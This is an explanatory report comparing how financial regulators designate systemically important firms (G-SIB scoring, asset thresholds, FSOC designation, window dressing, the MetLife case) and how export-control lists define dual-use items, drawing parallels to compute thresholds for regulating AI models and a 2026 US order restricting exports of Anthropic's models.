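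Suppose Alder is American and scores 240 points under method 2 for the four shared categories, plus 50 for short-term funding. Its total of 290 brings a surcharge of 1.5 percent, which applies because it is higher than the 1.0 percent under method 1. If every bank in the world then grows by 25 percent with the same mix of business, Alder's method 1 score stays at 138. Under method 2, the 240 points become 300, while the funding score stays at 50 because it depends on a ratio within the bank. The new total of 350 moves Alder into the next band and raises its surcharge to 2.0 percent.

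Something similar happened to the real banks. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18 percent while their method 1 scores fell by 3 percent. The Federal Reserve attributes the gap mainly to the fixed coefficients and argues that some of the increase reflects growth and inflation rather than greater systemic risk. In March 2026, it proposed dividing the coefficients for the four shared categories by 1.2 once, then adjusting all the coefficients each year for growth in nominal US gross domestic product (GDP), the dollar value of the economy's output. A bank that grew as fast as the economy would then keep the same score. The adjustment would use a three-year average of GDP growth and stop if that average turned negative, so that a recession would not raise capital requirements when banks could least afford it.

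The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on adjusting for inflation alone. Economies usually grow faster than prices, so a bank's score could then rise gradually even if the bank grew no faster than the economy. By 1 December 2026, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

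GDP growth is arguably a better yardstick for a bank than other banks are. If the whole banking industry doubled in size while the economy stood still, the failure of any large bank would do more harm, but method 1 scores would stay the same. Scores adjusted for GDP would rise. The Basel Committee's formula does not adjust for such a change automatically, though the committee can respond when it reviews its method every three years.

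The 10^26 threshold in American AI laws works like a fixed coefficient. A developer can tell from its own records whether it meets the threshold, and the law covers more models as training runs grow. A relative rule might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. That would keep the category small, but it would share method 1's weakness, because it would not cover more models if all of them became more dangerous together. A developer would also need to know how much compute its rivals used, which they usually keep secret.

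### The asset threshold for American banks

Congress chose a much simpler test for most large American banks. In 2010 it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis. Section 165 required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in total assets. A company that reached $50 billion was covered even if it only took deposits and made ordinary loans in a few states, and no official had to find that it was dangerous.

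In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets if it judged that risks to financial stability or to the bank's own soundness called for them. A company with $60 billion in assets was therefore no longer subject to most of section 165's standards, though it still needed a risk committee if its shares were publicly traded. For a company with $180 billion, the standards no longer applied automatically, but the Federal Reserve could still choose to apply them.

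In 2019, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators used their discretion to sort companies with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. Category I contains the American G-SIBs. Category II covers other companies with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity. Category III covers those with at least $250 billion in assets, or at least $75 billion in any one of short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet commitments. The rest are in Category IV, which has the lightest requirements.

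Total assets determine whether a bank enters the category system, but above $100 billion the rules also consider what the bank does. A bank with $180 billion in total assets would normally be in Category IV. If $80 billion of its business crosses borders, it belongs in Category II instead, alongside banks four times its size. Anthropic's proposal for AI also combines tests, but a developer has to meet both the compute and the financial condition, whereas a bank can move up a category by meeting any one test.

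A dollar threshold also tightens with inflation, because a bank can cross it without doing more business in real terms. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in June that banks wanted regulators to tie the triggers for stricter capital rules to economic growth. By December, according to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve was considering adjusting the fixed-dollar thresholds every five years in regulations that it alone issues. The Fed cannot adjust the $250 billion threshold in section 165, because Congress wrote it into the statute.

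### Case-by-case designation by FSOC

Section 165 would not have covered Lehman or AIG automatically in 2008, because neither was a bank holding company. To cover such companies, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Its ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, and nine others, most of whom head federal financial regulators. Section 113 allows FSOC to place a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer or an asset manager, under the Federal Reserve's supervision and its stricter standards. The company must be predominantly financial, which generally means at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets come from financial activities.

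FSOC can designate a company under either of two legal standards:

1. Material financial distress at the company could pose a threat to US financial stability.
2. The nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could pose such a threat.

The first standard concerns what would happen if the company got into serious trouble. Under the second, a healthy company can qualify because of the way it does business. The statute lists ten factors for FSOC to consider, including the company's borrowing and its importance as a source of credit, plus any other risk-related factor that FSOC considers appropriate. The statute does not assign weights to these factors. The European Commission has the same kind of freedom when it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act to designate AI models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

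A standard this open-ended gives thousands of financial companies little idea whether it covers them. In April 2012, FSOC therefore issued guidance describing a three-stage process that began with numerical measures and ended with judgement.

Stage 1 was a screen. A company went on to the next stage if it had at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets and met at least one of these further thresholds:

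- $30 billion in credit default swaps that pay out if the company defaults
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in debt outstanding
- total assets at least 15 times its equity
- debt due within a year equal to at least 10 percent of its total assets

A hypothetical insurer has $80 billion in assets, $8 billion in equity and $12 billion in debt, of which $2 billion falls due within a year. Few credit default swaps are written on it. Its assets are 10 times its equity and its short-term debt is 2.5 percent of its assets, so it is below the thresholds for credit default swaps, total debt, leverage and short-term debt. But it also has $4 billion in derivative liabilities, which is above the threshold for derivatives and enough to move it to Stage 2. A lender with $45 billion in assets would have been too small to reach Stage 2 through the screen, even if its assets were 30 times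 its equity, though FSOC kept the right to examine such a company.

In Stage 2, FSOC studied the remaining companies using public information and data that regulators already held. It grouped the statutory factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability indicated how far a company's distress might spread. Leverage, the risk of running out of cash and the amount of existing regulation indicated how vulnerable the company was to distress. The Basel score leaves vulnerability out. Litigants later disputed whether FSOC had to assess vulnerability before designating a company.

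Stage 3 brought in the company itself. FSOC notified it that it was under consideration, requested confidential data and invited it to submit written arguments. The analysis concentrated on three ways in which the company's distress could harm others:

- *Exposure*: its lenders, trading partners and investors could suffer losses large enough to put them in difficulty.
- *Asset liquidation*: it could have to sell its holdings so fast that prices fell and other firms with similar holdings lost money too.
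- *Critical function*: it could stop providing a service that its customers could not readily get elsewhere.

FSOC might have asked how many of Hazel's policyholders could cash in their policies at short notice, and which bonds Hazel would have to sell to pay them. FSOC had no formula for turning the answers into a decision, so Hazel could calculate whether it would reach Stage 2 but not whether FSOC would designate it.

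FSOC dropped the numerical screen when it replaced the guidance in 2019, but section 113, not the guidance, sets the legal procedure for designation. A proposed designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, which means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. FSOC must explain the proposal to the company in writing. The company then has 30 days to request a hearing, which FSOC must schedule within 30 days of the request. The company must make its case in writing unless FSOC agrees to hear it in person. FSOC has 60 days after the hearing to make its final decision, by the same two-thirds majority. In an emergency, FSOC can act without prior notice or a hearing and hear the company afterwards.

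A designated company has 30 days to challenge the decision in a federal district court. The judge may overturn it only if it was arbitrary and capricious, the usual American test for whether an agency has reasoned properly from the evidence. A judge who disagrees with a well-reasoned designation must still uphold it.

FSOC must also review every designation at least once a year, whereas under the EU AI Act the developer of a designated model has to request a reassessment. A company that wants to leave FSOC's list can sell the business that caused concern, borrow less or rely on longer-term funding, and then argue at the next review that it no longer meets either standard. But lifting a designation takes the same majority as imposing one, so four of the ten members, or the Treasury Secretary alone, can keep a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

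## How well has designation worked in finance?

The invented bank Alder scores 138, only 8 points above the G-SIB cutoff, and being on the list requires it to hold an extra €6 billion in common equity. Most of its score depends on its balance sheet on 31 December, the last day of its financial year. Alder therefore has a good reason to shrink slightly for that date, a practice supervisors call window dressing.

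### Smaller banks in December

A bank can easily shrink some parts of its balance sheet for a few days. In a repo (repurchase agreement), a bank sells a security and promises to buy it back at a set price, which amounts to a short-term secured loan. A bank can let its repos expire in late December and enter new ones in January.

Lowering the score for derivatives takes a little more work. Suppose Alder has one contract under which it pays a fixed interest rate on €100 million, and a matching contract under which it receives the same rate on €80 million. It can replace both with a single contract to pay on €20 million. Its exposure to interest rates stays the same, but the notional amount counted in the score drops from €180 million to €20 million. Traders call this compression. It is partly cosmetic, but a failed bank with fewer contracts is easier to wind down.

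Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018) at the European Central Bank looked for the pattern in euro area data in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* They estimated quarterly scores for 97 banks, including eight G-SIBs, between 2014 and 2017. The average score fell by 2.3 points in the last quarter of the year. G-SIBs' scores fell by a further 11.6 points, which would be enough to take Alder off the list. Among banks that had to report their scores, scores fell more at those that had been close to a line between two buckets the year before.

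Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, used data on 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020 to estimate how much these falls reduced capital requirements. Without the year-end falls, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year, three because they would have joined the G-SIB list and ten because they would have moved up a bucket. The relief came to more than €31 billion of common equity a year. Some G-SIBs cut their scores by more than 70 points, which is most of the width of a bucket.

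A fall in December may have causes other than banks gaming the score. Customers may want less business over the holidays, and some taxes and deposit insurance contributions also give banks a reason to look small at year-end. But one finding by Garcia and colleagues does point to gaming. Some G-SIBs also faced a national surcharge at least as high as the international one, so a lower G-SIB score would not have benefited them, and these banks behaved no differently from other large banks that reported their figures.

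The strongest evidence comes from Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024). In *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, they used confidential data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, covering most of the world market. They compared banks near a bucket line with banks further away, before and after the G-SIB rules took effect in 2016. The two groups behaved much alike before the rules, but afterwards the banks near a line cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. They attribute about half of the total year-end fall to the rules. That half is €30 trillion in notional value, or about 5 percent of the world total, although notional value is far larger than the money at stake. Derivatives' notional value makes up less than 7 percent of a bank's score. The evidence on repos was weaker.

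American banks also mostly used derivatives. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020), a Federal Reserve study, compared the eight American G-SIBs with 20 other large banks. Of 13 indicators, only the notional amount of derivatives showed a statistically significant fall in the fourth quarter, of 13.4 percent relative to the other banks. Short-term wholesale funding did not fall significantly. American banks report it as a daily average over the whole year, so shrinking it for a few days in December barely lowers the reported figure.

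The derivatives trade body ISDA and two other industry associations argue in their *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024) that the evidence for window dressing is not robust enough. That position is hard to defend given the comparison by Naylor and colleagues, at least for derivatives.

Migueis and Peirce (2025) asked whether the surcharge had led G-SIBs to reduce the systemic risk of their activities, and found limited evidence that banks managed their activities to avoid a higher surcharge. Banks near a threshold grew more slowly in a few areas, such as securities held for trading. This result is compatible with large falls in December. If both findings are right, the surcharge has changed banks' year-end balance sheets more reliably than it has changed their business. In *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか?*, himaginary (2025) quotes a study from Germany's central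 bank that similarly found that G-SIBs reversed their year-end cuts early in the new year. But Behn and colleagues also saw euro area G-SIBs' scores drift down over several years, as regulators had hoped.

Window dressing also harms banks that don't do it, because banks are scored relative to one another. Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the blinds on banks’ window dressing*, warn that these banks could face surcharges too high for their actual risk. They estimate that window dressing distorts year-end scores by up to 15 percent.

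In March 2024 the Basel Committee called window dressing unacceptable and proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. To lower its score under this rule, a bank would have to stay smaller all year, which the surcharge is meant to encourage. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October 2026, eight years after the European Central Bank's study. California's revenue test for AI developers avoids this problem because it counts revenue over a full calendar year.

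Outsiders may soon have less data for spotting such behaviour. The amendments came with a consultation on the wider scoring method. Later that month, *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) described the effect of raising the reporting threshold from €200 billion to €350 billion.

### Staying under a line, or leaving

An asset threshold instead encourages banks to stay just below it until they can move well past it with a single acquisition. New York Community Bancorp spent several years just under the $50 billion at which the Dodd-Frank Act's stricter standards then began. In October 2015 it agreed to buy Astoria Financial, which had about $15 billion in assets. The purchase would have taken it well over the threshold and spread the fixed cost of the new rules over a much bigger bank. The two banks called off the deal in December 2016.

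Congress then raised the thresholds, and the bank grew again by buying Flagstar in 2022 and much of the failed Signature Bank in March 2023. The second purchase took it past $100 billion, where stricter rules begin. In January 2024 it reported a loss and cut its dividend, partly to build up the capital and liquidity those rules require. One bank's history can't show how often thresholds decide the timing of mergers, which have many motives, but it does show how abruptly a threshold can affect a bank that crosses it.

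Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act stops some large bank holding companies from escaping stricter standards by giving up their banks. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, for example, were investment banks until they became bank holding companies during the panic of September 2008, and either could otherwise have escaped those standards by later giving up its bank. The section covers companies that had at least $50 billion in assets on 1 January 2010 and took part in the government's programme to put capital into banks. If one of them stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it as if FSOC had designated it. Lawyers call this the "Hotel California" provision, after the Eagles' song about a hotel whose guests can never leave.

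A company can leave by appealing to FSOC. Zions, a Utah bank with about $66 billion in assets, merged its holding company into its bank in 2018 and won its appeal. The provision also misses firms that became large after 2010. They can change their legal form without triggering it, because it applies only to a fixed group of companies from that year.

GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric, shed its designation by selling most of its business. It had more than $500 billion in assets when FSOC designated it in July 2013. In April 2015 General Electric announced the planned sales and said it would work with regulators to end the designation. When FSOC did so in June 2016, GE Capital's assets had fallen by more than half and it relied far less on short-term borrowing.

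Escaping the rules was one of General Electric's stated aims, so this was avoidance in a sense. But a firm that avoids a rule by becoming less dangerous has achieved the rule's purpose, unlike Alder's accountants in December. The permanence of the change matters more here than General Electric's motives, although some of the risk only moved to the buyers, which included Wells Fargo, already a G-SIB, and the investment firm Blackstone.

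### Thresholds that growth overtakes

In 2018, Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion. US nominal GDP had grown by about 37 percent since 2010, so a threshold that kept pace with it would have been about $69 billion. Most of the increase therefore reflected a new judgement about which banks were dangerous.

Regulators now want to separate routine adjustments from such judgements. EconoTimes reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that some of the Fed's dollar thresholds had not changed in four decades, and that this was hardest on small banks. Her plans extend beyond small banks and would let banks grow larger before tougher standards applied, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. Only Congress can change the thresholds in statute, and a Senate bill would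 index bank thresholds, according to Williams (2026) in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*.

The fixed coefficients in the American G-SIB score have caused a similar dispute. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported on 2 December that six American banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the international method. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, blames the coefficients. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, its economists Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue that surcharges rose because the economy grew, even though the banks had become no more systemically important. They consider the Federal Reserve's March proposal to adjust the coefficients only a partial remedy.

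The Forum's members would need less capital if the Federal Reserve went further. The criticism of fixed coefficients is still sound, though it does not establish whether the surcharges were high enough to begin with. Indexing keeps a threshold at the level officials first chose, even if that level was wrong.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and most of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit. Its parent company roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

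The bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the automatic threshold of $250 billion. Yet on 12 March, on the recommendation of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Treasury Secretary invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk so the government could protect every depositor in full. She did the same for Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets. Officials had not treated either bank as systemically important before it failed.

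The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, put part of the blame on the higher threshold. Under the rules before the 2018 and 2019 changes, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage requirement, which obliges a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets for 30 days of stress. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022. It would probably have had to fix the shortfall, or at least explain it, before the run. The review also found that the change in policy had made supervisors less assertive. The rules phased in so slowly that the bank's first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024, even though its assets had passed $100 billion in 2021.

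Others blame the bank's managers and its supervisors. The 2018 law still allowed the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to a bank of this size. Supervisors had already found serious problems and had 31 findings open against the bank when it failed. The 2022 stress test would not have helped much, because its main scenario assumed falling interest rates. It is also unclear whether any ordinary liquidity rule could have saved a bank that lost about a quarter of its deposits in a day and expected to lose another $100 billion the next morning.

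The second account explains the run itself more convincingly, while the first explains why nobody made the bank prepare for one. A lower threshold would have helped mainly by subjecting the bank to liquidity rules. Total assets were a poor guide to the danger, which came from depositors who were uninsured, closely connected and able to move their money by phone. The Basel score would have been no better a guide, because Silicon Valley Bank had little cross-border or derivatives business compared with the world's largest banks.

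### MetLife in court

FSOC designated four companies between 2013 and 2014, and by late 2018 it supervised none of them through designation.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote, after it reduced its debt and derivatives |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote, after it sold more than half its assets |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote, though its assets had grown |
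| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

MetLife, a life insurer, was the only one of the four to sue. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned the designation as arbitrary and capricious, for three reasons.

FSOC had departed from its own 2012 guidance, which made a company's vulnerability to distress part of the analysis. In MetLife's case, FSOC assumed the company was in distress and considered only the consequences. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change, but FSOC insisted that it had not changed its policy.

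The judge also found the analysis of the consequences inadequate. FSOC had added up other firms' exposures without properly accounting for collateral and other protections. It had not estimated the actual losses or shown how they would damage the wider economy.

Finally, FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The statute lets FSOC weigh any other risk-related factor it deems "appropriate". The Supreme Court had held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that a regulator deciding whether a rule was "appropriate and necessary" had to consider cost, and Collyer applied the same reasoning to FSOC.

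FSOC's defenders dispute all three points. They argue that Section 113 takes a company's distress as given, because the test is whether that distress "could" threaten financial stability. A test of likelihood would also have missed AIG, since few people expected it to fail even two years beforehand. Precise estimates of losses in a future panic would be guesses, because the losses depend on which other firms are in trouble at the time. The word "appropriate" in the statute refers to risk-related factors, which don't include a company's compliance costs.

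The reply on cost and the reading of "could" both seem strong. The judge's argument about the guidance was stronger than his others, because FSOC had told companies that it would assess their vulnerability and then did not. But FSOC could have fixed this by rewriting the guidance. No higher court ruled on the case, because the government appealed under President Obama but dropped the appeal under President Trump in January 2018.

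MetLife shrank anyway, because it had announced before the ruling that it would separate much of its American retail business. That business became an independent company, Brighthouse Financial, in 2017.

### Regulating firms or activities

Prudential's release reflected a broader change in FSOC's thinking. Designation is entity-based regulation, because its rules apply to a firm as a whole. Activity-based regulation sets rules for an activity, such as securities lending, whoever does it. In December 2019 FSOC gave priority to the activity-based approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* lists the new conditions for designating a company. FSOC would first have to find that an activity-based approach could not deal with the risk. It would then assess how likely the company was to get into distress, and designate it only if the expected benefits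 justified the costs. Companies would also get chances to fix the problem before and after designation.

Two of these conditions, likelihood and cost, turned the disputed parts of the MetLife ruling into general policy. International regulators were moving in the same direction. The Financial Stability Board began publishing a list of globally important insurers in 2013 but stopped updating it in 2017 while it worked on an activity-based approach.

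There are good arguments for that approach. The Congressional Research Service points to the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which more than 1,000 small institutions failed. None of them was systemically important alone, so a regulator looking for dangerous firms would have found nothing to designate. Designating one of two similar competitors also puts it under much heavier rules, and risky business may then move to the other. Insurers also worried that the Federal Reserve would regulate them as if they were banks. It never finished the relevant rules, so we don't know whether it would have. Asset managers make the related argument that they invest their customers' money and may be less likely to fail in a panic, even if selling by their funds spreads it.

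In *Regulating Entities and Activities*, Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019) accept that activity-based rules can address some problems that designation cannot, such as many firms taking the same risk, but they object to treating the two approaches as substitutes. A firm's danger depends on how its activities and risk management fit together, so regulating each activity separately can miss the combined risk. AIG, for example, lost money on credit default swaps and securities lending at the same time, and a supervisor of either activity would have seen only part of the problem.

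Jeremy Kress, a former lawyer at the Federal Reserve, and his co-authors also argue that an activity-based approach cannot work in the United States without major reform. They point out that FSOC can only recommend that other agencies regulate an activity, and those agencies are free to ignore it. For some activities, no federal agency has the power to act. Insurance, for example, is mostly a matter for the states.

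FSOC's record supports them on this point. By 2019 it had used its activity-based authority only once, in 2012, to recommend changes to money market funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its own reforms in 2014, which Kress and colleagues describe as less aggressive than FSOC's proposals. In March 2020 investors again rushed to withdraw money from some of these funds, and the Federal Reserve had to support them for the second time in twelve years.

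In November 2023, under Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, FSOC replaced the 2019 guidance. The new guidance dropped the preference for activity-based rules, the cost-benefit test and the assessment of how likely a company was to get into distress. Yellen had argued that a designation under the old guidance could take six years. But FSOC designated no company under the new guidance before the administration changed in January 2025. In December 2025, her successor, Scott Bessent, announced that FSOC would focus more on economic growth and the burden of regulation.

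The legal standards for designation have not changed since 2010, but FSOC has twice reversed its view on whether to consider the likelihood of a firm's distress and the cost of designating it. Banks can calculate their G-SIB scores, but a large insurer trying to predict whether it will be designated systemically important has to consider who will be Treasury Secretary, because every designation needs the Secretary's vote.

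## How do export-control lists define a dual-use item?

A company that makes thermal cameras has an easier task than that insurer, because it can compare a camera's data sheet with a control list, a published list of items that need an export licence, before shipping the camera abroad. Thermal cameras are dual-use because firefighters use them to see through smoke and soldiers use them to aim at night. One entry covers cameras with a common kind of uncooled heat sensor, but a note exempts those that record at most nine frames a second. That rate is fast enough to find a leak in a roof but too slow to follow a fast target.

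### From Wassenaar to national law

The camera entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has operated since 1996 without a treaty. Its members revise a list of dual-use items by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Each government writes the list into its own law and decides which licences to grant.

The European Union does this in Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Annex I also includes the lists of other international groups, which cover missiles, nuclear equipment, and chemical and biological weapons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the Commerce Control List and adds entries that no other country has agreed to. The cameras are item 6.A.3 on the Wassenaar list and 6A003 on the European and American lists.

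Americans call this code an Export Control Classification Number. Each part of 6A003 has a meaning:

- *6* is the category, sensors and lasers. There are ten categories, numbered from 0 to 9.
- *A* is the product group, finished equipment and components. B stands for testing and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which means know-how.
- *0* usually indicates the main reason for control, here national security. A 1 would indicate missiles, and a 9 usually marks a control that the United States adopted alone.
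- *03* is a serial number.

An exporter checks the item's reasons for control against the destination in a chart of countries, so the same camera can need a licence for one country but not another. Items that fall under the American rules but match no entry are classed as EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, and most need no export licence.

### The drafting tools

| Tool | What decides whether the control applies | Example |
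|---|---|---|
| Technical parameter | Performance | A thermal camera that records more than nine frames a second |
| Description of a task | Function | Software that trains a neural network to find objects in aerial images |
| "Specially designed" | Connection to a listed item, and why the maker developed it | A pump for a military aircraft |
| Mass-market note | How companies sell the product | The encryption in an ordinary phone |
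| Exclusion for published technology | Whether the public can already get it | A program that anyone may download and share |
| Catch-all control | End use or end user | An unlisted camera for a missile programme |

A technical parameter works best when inspectors can measure it on the item itself. A customs officer can check a camera's frame rate, for example, but nobody can determine a model's training compute from its finished weights. A threshold on the number of training operations therefore depends on the records of the developer or its cloud provider.

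Sometimes no numerical threshold separates the dangerous version of a product from the harmless one, so officials describe a task instead. In January 2020, BIS used this approach in entry 0D521, which covered certain software for training neural networks on aerial and satellite images. The entry applied only to software that let a user mark examples of an object, standardise them for size, colour and rotation, train a network on them and then find the object in other images. This definition is precise, but it would not have covered a program that skipped the standardising step, even if the program worked just as well.

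No list can name every part of every aircraft, so many entries cover whatever a manufacturer has "specially designed" for a listed item. The Wassenaar list uses the phrase without defining it. In 2013 the United States adopted a two-step definition, known as catch and release. The first step catches an item if its development gave it the properties responsible for reaching the performance described in an entry. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item, including screws.

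The second step releases parts, accessories and software on any of six grounds. One ground covers screws and other fasteners, whatever they hold together. Another covers a part that matches the function, performance, form and fit of one that manufacturers already use in an unlisted or only lightly controlled product. For example, the first step catches a hydraulic pump for a military transport plane, but the second releases it if an airliner in production uses an equivalent pump. If no airliner does, the manufacturer can still get the pump released by proving, with documents from the time of development, that it developed the pump for both kinds of aircraft. Intention also matters under California's SB 53, but there it brings a developer under the law.

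Mass-market notes exempt items because of how they are sold. Every modern phone, for example, contains encryption strong enough to meet the Wassenaar parameter, so a note exempts encryption products that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help, provided that users cannot easily change the encryption. The EU AI Act does the opposite and counts a large number of business users in favour of designating a model. Both approaches make sense, because an export licence is meant to keep an item from certain people, which is hopeless once it is widely sold, whereas the AI Act makes a provider manage harms that grow with the number of users.

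Published technology and software mostly fall outside American export control. Something counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library or a website. The exemption protects scientific exchange, and controlling a file that anyone can download would achieve little. But it also lets a developer free its software from control by publishing it, which is the worst outcome if the software is dangerous. The United States has made a few exceptions, including one for files for 3D-printing guns.

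Catch-all controls require a licence for unlisted items because of how the buyer may use them. Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it to the authorities and wait for their decision. American rules can apply as soon as the exporter has "knowledge" of such a use, which includes awareness that it is highly probable.

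The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) combines several of these tools in one rule. Since 19 November 2026, exporters of advanced chips have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" has a numerical threshold, which applies to linked data centres together. Recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Whether a chip needs a licence can thus depend on who rents the data centre's computing power, how much they rent and what they use it for.

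American officials can also tell a single exporter that it needs a licence, through what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It does not publish them, and broader public restrictions often follow.

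### Entry 4E091

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration added AI model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips, and it had no counterpart on the Wassenaar list. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the entry's target as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.

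Its definition had five parts:

1. The controlled item was the model's weights. Neither the chatbot built on them nor the answers it gave were part of the entry.
2. The parameter was training with at least 10^26 operations.
3. Published weights were outside the entry, however much compute the developer had used, because published technology is outside the regulations as a whole.
4. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also outside it, even above 10^26, since a foreign buyer could simply download something better. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a summary in a database of AI policies, calls the threshold adjustable.
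5. Fine-tuned versions of open models stayed outside unless the additional training was substantial.

The fifth part solves a problem that the third creates. If a hospital fine-tunes an open model on its own records, the resulting weights are unpublished. If the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, a strict reading would put the hospital's version under export control while the original remained freely available.

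An exporter needed a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close partners. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, is American and has trained its chatbot further, bringing the total training compute to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If no open model was stronger, Larch would have needed a licence to send the weights to a Brazilian company. Brazilians could have kept using the chatbot over the internet, because they would not have received the weights. The entry therefore guarded against losing control of a model's weights but did little to limit how foreign customers used the model.

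The entry never took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Just Security quotes the administration as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. The Commerce Department also objected that the rule treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed 4E091 from the list.

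These complaints were about the licensing system and its effect on industry and allies, not about where the entry drew the line between models. The entry's withdrawal is therefore not evidence against 10^26 as a threshold. There is no evidence that the threshold works either, because nobody ever had to apply it. Grok 3, the first model to pass it, came out a month after BIS published the entry.

### The order of 12 June 2026

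On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Three days later, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department covering both.

The order was an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its central sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included deemed exports, which means giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The order therefore applied to some of Anthropic's own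 employees, but not to permanent residents, whom American regulations do not count as foreign persons.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the catch-all control for military intelligence, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries like China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models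 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that officials feared such diversion. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the emerging-technology power before.

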